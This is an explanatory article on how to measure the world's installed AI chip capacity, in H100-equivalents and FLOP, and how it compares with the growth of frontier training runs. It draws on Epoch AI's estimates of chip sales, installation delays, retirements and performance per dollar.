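# Installed AI chip capacity and the growth of frontier training runs

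## AI chips, operations and training runs

AI companies train their models on specialised processors called AI chips. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computing used in frontier training runs (the largest of their time) has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Training runs have therefore been growing faster than the supply of chips they use. If both rates held, a single run would eventually need more chips than exist, so one of the rates must change. How soon depends on the share of the world's chips that one run uses now, which can be calculated with a few units and one equation.

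### Chips and what companies do with them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, performs many multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the work in a neural network. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that has become the field's standard for comparison. It also gives a power draw of about 1,000 watts for a single AI chip at full load, roughly the same as a microwave oven.

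One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, so companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and the network the chips use to exchange results as they work on a shared calculation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified xAI's Colossus as the leading system of March 2025, with 200,000 AI chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. The company that trains a model often does not own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a developer's fleet here means every chip the developer can use, owned or rented.

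"Compute" is computing power treated as a resource. An AI developer divides its compute among training new models, running research experiments, and inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, such as a chatbot's replies to customers. Experiments include testing ideas in small "derisking" runs before the company commits to them at full scale, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released.

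*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Inference cost a further $1.8 billion, according to the press reports that Epoch AI used. Denain and Wu also studied two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after a failed job.

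Analysts nearly always use "training compute" to mean the compute for the final run alone. Counting experiments as well can change how models compare. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The final run has distinct stages. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the model receives a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters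 to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by writers of the International AI Safety Report, states that developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models.

Reinforcement learning complicates the division between training and inference because the model has to write each attempt before it can be scored, and writing is inference. The model produces one token after another, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. Accounts of training compute still include this work because it goes into making the model. Denain and Wu count pretraining and everything after it as one final run, and the figures below do the same.

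### Operations and operations per second

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip often multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total in a single step, which counts as two FLOP. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data centre is its number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

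The size of a training run is an amount of computation, measured in FLOP, while the capacity of chips is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. The two units are easy to confuse, especially because product sheets write "FLOPS" for the speed. The Institute for Progress illustrates the difference with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which would take more than 60,000 years to train on an iPhone 12. The phone would do the same amount of work as the data centre where OpenAI trained the model, only more slowly. Comparing the size of a run with the world's chip stock therefore also requires a length of time.

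A chip's speed also depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's specification lists twice these speeds, 1,979 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit, because NVIDIA assumes sparsity, a condition in which half the entries in a table of parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Training does not ordinarily meet that condition, so analysts use the lower "dense" speeds. The figure of 1,979 trillion can therefore refer to either the dense 8-bit speed or the sparse 16-bit speed, and confusing the two produces an error of a factor of two.

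### The size of a training run

With these units, the compute of a run is a product of four quantities:

**run compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × duration (seconds)**

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from their own memory and for results from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

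Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Colossus had reached that size by September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the chips together peak at 9.89e19 FLOP/s, where "e19" means "times ten to the nineteenth power". At 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.96e19 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.4e26 FLOP. The total would be 2.6e26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.3e26 FLOP at 50%.

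For comparison, Epoch AI's guide applies the equation to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 on an older Nvidia chip, the V100. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, or the equivalent of 2,500 chips running for one day. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP, about one forty-thousandth of the hypothetical run above.

The equation multiplies the number of chips by the number of days, so 200,000 H100s would finish the same 3.4e26 FLOP in 50 days, and 50,000 would need 200 days. An estimate of how many chips a run needs is therefore incomplete without a duration. Training compute can also grow faster than the number of chips used, at least for a while, if developers train for longer or switch to faster chips.

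Numerical precision also affects the total, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation alike as one FLOP. If the developer in the example switched to 8-bit arithmetic and kept utilisation at 40%, the same chips would perform about 6.8e26 FLOP in the hundred days.

Reinforcement learning probably achieves lower utilisation than pretraining. For pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about it. At 10% utilisation, each FLOP occupies a chip for four times as long as at 40%. A run with a long reinforcement-learning stage can therefore occupy many chips for months even if its total number of operations is modest.

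There is a second route to the size of a run, which avoids utilisation altogether. When a standard language model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six:

**training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

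For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. By this count, 3.4e26 FLOP would train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 57 trillion tokens. Epoch AI prefers this method where developers publish enough detail, since the hardware method generally requires a guess at utilisation. The factor of six applies to training, while inference needs only the first step, which takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token.

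### Adding up unlike chips

The example used a single type of chip, but real fleets mix several, and a count of chips would treat an old processor and a new one as equal. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, comes to 0.66 H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses the highest speed that a chip reaches with numbers of 8 bits or more, so the faster 4-bit modes of recent chips do not count. The other ratios in the table below follow from Epoch AI's chip production data, which list both the number of chips and their H100-equivalents.

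| AI chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | about 500,000 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | about 320,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 | about 150,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | 100,000 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | about 43,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | about 40,000 |

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can considerably change how large a site appears. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or about 470,000 H100e. Fewer than 190,000 Nvidia B200s would provide the same computing power.

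H100e measures speed at 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the worked example used 16-bit. Multiplying a fleet's size in H100e by 1,979 trillion operations per second and then applying the utilisation of a 16-bit run will overstate the possible compute by a factor of two. For a 16-bit run, the multiplier should be 989 trillion, provided that the other chips, like the H100, work half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. H100e also ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly for inference. Epoch AI added a separate index covering these in November 2026, listed on its *AI chips* page.

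### Growth factors and doubling times

Sources express growth sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, its doubling time in months is

**12 × log 2 ÷ log *g***

with logarithms of any base, as long as both are the same. A factor of 2.5 a year, the dashboard's figure for chip sales, gives 9 months. A factor of 3.3, which Epoch AI had earlier fitted to chip sales from 2022 onwards, gives 7 months, and the factor of 5 for training runs gives a little over 5. Some charts use orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year instead, and there 2.5 becomes 0.40 and 5 becomes 0.70.

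Doubling times of nine and five months can understate the difference in growth. Over three years, a quantity that grows 2.5 times a year becomes about 16 times as large, while one that grows 5 times a year becomes 125 times as large. Dividing 5 by 2.5 gives 2, so at these rates the compute of a frontier run doubles every year relative to the computing power of a quarter's chip sales. With 3.3 in place of 2.5, that doubling takes about 20 months.

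## What counts as the installed base

The share of the world's AI chips that one training run uses depends on which chips are counted. The installed base is the capacity of all working AI chips in data centres at a given date, with each chip weighted by its speed. It excludes broken chips and chips in warehouses, but includes idle working chips because somebody could put them to use the same day.

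Published totals often measure something other than the installed base. Some count chips when they are manufactured or sold, before they are installed, and others count only the chips that one company owns or uses. The examples below come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip sales and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Capacity | What it counts | Example |
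|---|---|---|
| Made | Chips that have left production | Cambricon, a Chinese designer: 127,673 chips in 2025 |
| Sold | Chips for which the designer has recorded revenue | Cambricon: 117,436 chips in 2025 |
| Delivered | Chips that have reached the buyer | Amazon: about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early February 2026 |
| Operational | Chips installed and working (the installed base) | World: about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
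| Owned | Chips that belong to one company | Google: about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
| Used | Chips on which one company can run its own work, rented ones included | OpenAI: about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 |

Owned and used capacity are two ways of dividing up the same chips. A Trainium2 that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents counts toward Amazon's owned capacity and Anthropic's used capacity, so adding the two would count it twice. Epoch AI keeps separate databases for chips sold, owned and used, and announced the last one in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

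### The delay between sale and operation

In its public database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI aims to count chips that buyers have received and could install, whether or not they have installed them. But much of the evidence is sales revenue, which a chip designer may record before a data centre receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a firm that assembles servers. By this count, buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

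Epoch AI estimates how much of that was running by using the sales total from an earlier date. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, the operating capacity at the end of 2025 was everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it was everything sold by the end of June, or about 12 million.

A delay of a few months matters this much because the stock is growing so fast. When a stock multiplies by *g* each year, the fraction of it that arrived in the last *t* years is

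**1 − 1 ÷ *g*ᵗ**

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. With *g* = 3, the formula implies that 24% of all capacity was added in the last quarter and 42% in the last half-year, close to the 20% and 40% in Epoch AI's figures.

There is little evidence on how long the delay actually is. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". These figures exclude the time between the chip designer's sale and delivery. A delay of one quarter, which Epoch AI uses as its reference case, therefore looks more plausible than two, at least for a company as experienced as CoreWeave.

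The choice of total can raise a training run's calculated share of installed capacity by two-thirds. A run on 200,000 H100e would have used 1% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, 1.25% of the capacity in operation assuming a one-quarter delay, and 1.7% assuming a two-quarter delay.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power. It publishes its revenue every quarter but seldom the number of chips it has sold. Epoch AI therefore starts from Nvidia's revenue for "compute", which excludes most networking equipment, and subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip types, mainly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about each product. It then divides each type's revenue by an average price to estimate the number of chips sold, and multiplies that number by the chip's H100e ratio to estimate their total computing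 capacity.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Epoch AI puts the effective price of a B200 in its usual system at $33,000 to $42,000. If all the revenue came from B200s at those prices, Nvidia sold between 260,000 and 330,000 of them. At 2.5 H100e each, they added between 650,000 and 830,000 H100e.

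Price is the least certain number in this calculation. Nvidia sells some chips on their own and some inside complete servers, so its revenue per chip can exceed the price of the chip alone. Large customers also negotiate unpublished discounts. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this.

One good check on the result is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is slightly high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is about 15% low. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the net shortfall is about 0.85 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total of 16 million at that time.

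AMD requires an extra step because it reports a single revenue figure for its AI chips and its ordinary data centre processors. AMD has disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that the main product line first passed $1 billion in a quarter that spring. Epoch AI interpolates the other quarters from these figures, but has to guess for 2025. It estimates that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of AMD's data centre revenue in the second quarter of that year.

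Google's TPUs have no market price to divide by, since until recently Google was their only buyer. It designs them with Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion of revenue from AI hardware in 2025, of which roughly 65% came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. It estimates the price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin:

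**price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)**

A TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce. At a 60% margin, the formula gives a price of $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. The older v6e comes to only about $4,100, so the estimated number of chips depends heavily on how the money was split between versions. Epoch AI bases that split largely on conversations with people who know the TPU programme.

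The main evidence for Amazon is a sentence in its February 2026 results that describes 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Huawei discloses little, so Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025 it estimates about 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 600,000 of the newer 910C, or 530,000 H100e in total. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's whole output at 200,000 chips, but that figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Cambricon publishes unit sales in its annual report. After subtracting about 7,000 small chips for devices outside data centres, Epoch AI estimates about 110,000 AI chips for 2025, or less than 30,000 H100e.

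### Errors, revisions and missing chips

Epoch AI estimates its uncertainty by simulation where it can. A program repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing prices, margins and product shares at random from their plausible ranges, and the spread of the results gives a 90% interval. The intervals in Epoch AI's database apply to particular chips and periods, and in most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower. The interval for the world total should be proportionally narrower because some errors cancel, but an error in the price of a popular Nvidia chip would directly affect the total.

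Past revisions also indicate the likely size of the error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026, after Amazon's disclosure, the group cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. This removed only about 0.7 million H100e, under 4% of the world total. Two months earlier, the group had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of all TPUs by 36%, but the number of TPUs by only 5%. Experts had told Epoch AI that Google moves to new versions faster than the model assumed, so more of the chips were fast ones.

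Epoch AI's estimates leave out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch judges that together these probably supply less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. As of February 2026, the estimates also omitted Amazon's Trainium3 for lack of evidence on volumes. Gaming chips are out of scope. These omissions lower the total, countering the upward effect of counting chips that are not yet running.

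### The total in 2026

When Epoch AI launched the database, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, and the surrounding servers and buildings would roughly double that. The later figure of 20 million covers chips up to the end of 2025.

Extending the estimate through 2026 requires an assumption about growth. The difference between 20 million and 16 million implies sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, buyers acquired about 19 million more by the end of September 2026, bringing the total sold to nearly 40 million. The total would reach about 50 million by the end of December. With a one-quarter delay between sale and installation, the installed base at the end of 2026 would be about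 40 million H100e.

These extrapolations could easily be off by several million in either direction. They are loosely consistent with one partial figure for 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, with the capacity of 2 million H100e, in its third fiscal quarter. That would be a little under a third of the extrapolated world sales for those months, which is consistent with Nvidia's usual share of more than 60%.

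### Counting known sites

A more direct approach is to list the world's AI data centres and add them up. Pilz and colleagues did this for 2019 to early 2025, searching company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus, with chips suited to training large models, that was at least 1% as fast as the leading such system at the time it started up. In March 2025, when the leading system, Colossus, had 200,000 chips, the threshold was about 2,000 H100s. They found 501 systems.

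They estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's capacity. They got that share by comparing their total with estimates of chip production and sales, so the list of sites is not an independent check on the sales method. Scaling the dataset up to the whole world would mean multiplying by between five and ten, a range as wide as Epoch AI's interval for a single chip. Coverage is also uneven. For example, Google seldom publicises where its TPUs are. A change in what companies disclose could also look like a change in what they have built.

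The dataset has much better coverage of the systems that matter most for training. It includes about half of those used in the 25 largest training runs that Epoch AI had recorded by March 2025. It also gives each system's location and starting date, which sales figures lack. A list of sites is therefore better evidence than sales of how large a single data centre can get, though sales are better for estimating the world total.

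The mistaken Trainium2 estimate came from extrapolating too far from evidence about two campuses. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that these campuses held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, it had to guess what fraction of all Trainium2 chips they held. Reasonable guesses gave totals from 1.3 to 2.7 million, and Amazon's figure was near the bottom of that range.

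### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Whichever chips an analyst counts, the total in H100e depends on one specification, each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Most chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits, so 16-bit speeds would give them the same ratio to the H100.

The reported speeds of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 make it an exception. Its reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second makes it 0.26 H100e, but its reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion would make it 0.35. The two figures come from different press reports, and one may be wrong. Huawei's 910C has no published 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI doubles its 16-bit speed.

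An Nvidia A100 is worth about 0.16 of an H100 doing 8-bit training, half its official 0.32. The official figure uses the A100's 8-bit speed of 624 trillion operations per second, which applies only to whole numbers. Because 8-bit training on an H100 uses numbers with a fractional part, a developer training on A100s would have to use 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed. The error is small for the world total because A100s make up so little of it, but it would matter to a laboratory with many A100s.

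Memory is a larger omission. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so each counts as one H100e, but the H200 has faster memory and more of it, 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, an H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text per second as an H100 with one widely used 70-billion-parameter model. The firm also gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Eight H200s can hold the model, but eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes between them, so an operator using them has to store the parameters less precisely or spread the model over more machines.

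A chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, so faster memory raises output even if the chip's peak speed is unchanged. Faster links between chips have a similar effect when a model is spread over many of them.

Counting memory speed instead of arithmetic would also have problems. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Groq's chips store data on the processor itself, not in the separate high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia and Google use, and move it roughly 15 times as fast as a B200 does. A tally of high-bandwidth memory would leave these chips out.

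### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Its unit is the GB300, a recent Nvidia system built around the B300 chip, whereas the older measure uses the H100.

The two measures give very different growth rates. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. At these rates, the first doubles in about five and a half months and the second in almost nine. The average unit of 8-bit speed therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic inference over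 the year.

Even a good index of inference has to fix the chips' operating conditions. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced almost 49,000 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of machine produced only 804 tokens per second, but each user received 161. Total output was 61 times as high in the first test, but each user waited five times as long for the same text. A company whose customers need fast responses would therefore measure a much lower capacity for the same rack than a company processing documents overnight.

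H100e remains the better measure for questions about training. It measures a chip's speed in operations, and analysts also count the size of a training run in operations. In pretraining, chips process large batches of text together and reuse each parameter many times after fetching it, so memory speed limits them less. Memory and the connections between chips still matter. The H800, for example, counts as a full H100e, although its slower connections may reduce its performance in a large cluster. The training equation accounts for such losses through utilisation.

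Reinforcement learning weakens the case somewhat, because much of that stage is inference. If developers devote more of each run to reinforcement learning, a fleet's inference capacity will be a better guide to how quickly they can finish. But training compute is still a count of operations, so its 5-fold growth should be compared with the 2.6-fold growth in the supply of operations, not the 4.6-fold growth of inference capacity.

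### Retired and broken chips

Chips leave the installed base when they break or when their owners retire them. Owners may replace working chips with newer ones that do far more with the same electricity and floor space. Epoch AI estimates a typical lifespan of three to six years but doesn't subtract retired or failed chips from its totals. The totals therefore include all chips sold since its records begin, in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other designers.

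Rapid growth keeps the resulting error small. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year, the capacity that existed *n* years ago is 1 ÷ *g*ⁿ of today's. At 2.5 times a year, the stock of four years ago is 1/39 of today's, or 2.6%. If every chip stopped working after four years, the total would be less than 3% too high. With a three-year lifespan, the 2.6% would rise to 6.4%, still much less than the 20% that a one-quarter installation delay removed at the end of 2025.

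Failures at a younger age matter only slightly more, because in a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, the average unit of capacity is only about 13 months old and has had little time to break. If 5% of chips failed beyond repair each year, the installed base would be about 5% smaller than the sales total.

All of this depends on continued growth. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, the capacity of four years earlier would still make up 35% of the total, and a lot of new capacity would be needed to replace it when it retired. If sales stopped growing and chips lasted four years, a quarter of the installed base would wear out every year, and new chips would only replace those that wore out.

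## How production and better chips make the installed base grow

The world's stock of AI chips grows because buyers install far more capacity each year than they retire. Leaving out retirements, which are small while growth is fast, the stock is a running total:

**stock at the end of a year = stock at the start + additions during the year**

Some published figures for the growth of AI compute describe the installed stock, and others describe additions to it. The two rates match only after additions have grown steadily for several years. When sales speed up or slow down, growth in the stock follows with a delay.

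### Stock and additions

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips sold tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e. On that estimate, the stock started the year at about 6.7 million and buyers added 13.3 million. The table below projects the stock, in millions of H100e, for two cases. In one, additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and in the other, they grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then stay flat.

| Year | Additions, growing 2.5× a year | Stock | Growth of stock | Additions, flat after 2026 | Stock | Growth of stock |
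|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× | 33 | 87 | 1.6× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× | 33 | 120 | 1.4× |

If additions grow steadily, the stock's growth settles at the same 2.5. If additions stay flat, manufacturers sell as many chips in 2028 as in 2026, but growth slows because each year's sales are a smaller fraction of the existing stock. The 53 million for the end of 2026 is a little higher than the 50 million calculated earlier from quarterly sales because it starts from all of 2025 rather than its last quarter.

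The same arithmetic explains how the stock could triple in 2025 when, by Epoch AI's estimate, additions were only 2.7 times those of 2024. Those figures imply additions of about 4.9 million H100e in 2024 and a stock of 1.7 million at the start of that year. The stock therefore nearly quadrupled in 2024 and tripled in 2025, as its growth rate gradually slowed after a jump in sales in 2023.

### Why the published growth rates differ

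Epoch AI has published three growth rates for AI computing capacity, and they measure different things.

| Growth per year | 90% interval | What grows | Whose chips | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 2.2–2.5× | Stock | Nvidia | 2019 to early 2025 |
| 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× | Additions | All major designers | 2022 to 2025 |
| 2.5× | Not stated | Additions | All major designers | Since 2024 |

Epoch AI based the 2.3× estimate on Nvidia's data centre revenue, assuming that 80% of it came from AI chips. It shifted the revenue three months later to allow for installation. It divided the money among chip models using its own list of known computing clusters. The list covers only about 20% of the spending, so Epoch AI assumed that the missing clusters held the same mix of chips. It also assumed that the price of each model falls by 30% a year. It then multiplied the number of chips by their 16-bit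 speeds, subtracted failed chips, and fitted an exponential curve to the running total.

To account for failed chips, Epoch AI assumed a mean lifespan of five years. The two sources of evidence on failures differ widely. An older cluster of 18,688 Nvidia processors had a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per chip. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or about nine years per chip. Epoch AI repeated its calculation with lifespans of three and nine years, and the growth rate stayed at 2.3× in both cases, as one would expect when most of the chips are new.

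Epoch AI describes its 3.3× estimate as growth in "total available computing capacity", but it fitted the trend to the H100e sold each quarter, which are additions to the installed base. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes growth look slightly faster than it was. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of AI chips at the time.

The surge in sales in 2023 has a much larger effect on that rate. In Epoch AI's data, sales rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a factor of 5.9. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush to buy chips, and the H100 supplied nearly 80% of the capacity sold at the end of that year. A trend line that begins in 2022 includes this jump. Epoch AI finds growth of 2.5× when the line begins in 2024 instead.

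The surge had less effect on the installed stock of Nvidia chips because buyers already had many older chips. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the stock grew about 2.5-fold in each year from 2020 to 2022, 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024. Because of the three-month installation delay, the large number of chips sold in late 2023 entered the stock in 2024.

The two methods give different growth rates but agree closely on quantities. The Nvidia stock estimate rose by about 2.5e21 FLOP/s in 2024, which equals 2.5 million H100s at their 16-bit speed. The sales data, shifted by the same three months, also give 2.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Both estimates start from Nvidia's revenue, so they are not fully independent, but they split it among chip models in different ways.

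The 2.5× rate is the best guide to chip supply in late 2026 because it is the most recent and covers all major designers. It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of a slowdown in that period, but it was not statistically significant, meaning ordinary variation between quarters could have produced it. The period contains only about ten quarters, so a moderate slowdown would be hard to detect. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull in sales of computing power before faster chips arrived. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

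### More chips and faster chips

Additions grow when manufacturers make more chips and when each chip is faster. The yearly growth factors multiply:

**growth in capacity = growth in number of chips × growth in speed per chip**

Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Together, these made the largest systems about 2.5 times faster each year. The equal split describes individual clusters at the frontier, not the world's total chip output, though it is convenient for rough calculations.

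World sales have been less regular. During the 5.9-fold surge of 2023, the number of chips sold per quarter rose from about 277,000 to 869,000, a factor of 3.1, and average capacity per chip rose from 0.33 to 0.61 H100e, a factor of 1.9. Manufacturers achieved most of the increase by making more chips, but the switch from the A100 to the H100 nearly doubled the effect.

More recently, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of quarterly shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, which would make the average chip about 21% faster (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21). The second-quarter shipments work out to about 485,000 chips averaging 2.1 H100e each, compared with 2.5 in the third quarter.

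That new average is higher than the 2.3 H100e of the TPU v7, so some of the chips were probably a newer type. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during the quarter. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, but one quarter with a new product is weak evidence of the long-run rate. In this example, counting chips alone would miss a good part of the growth.

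### Spending and performance per dollar

Growth in additions can also be split into growth in spending on chips and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance of all the chips sold by their total price, so a widely sold chip affects the result more than a cheap chip that few buyers can get. In the late 2025 data, Nvidia's GB300 provided 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, Amazon's Trainium2 provided 4.4 times as much, and Google's TPU v6e provided 5.9 times as much. The comparison favors Google and Amazon because Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its own large profit margin.

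Performance per dollar has improved in jumps. It rose by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers mostly bought H100s at fairly stable prices. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell, which went from 20% of chip spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. New generations cost more per chip, but their speed has risen faster than their price. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance.

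Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures shows how the source of growth changed.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024 the additional capacity came mainly from additional money. In 2025 better chips contributed more than the increase in spending did.

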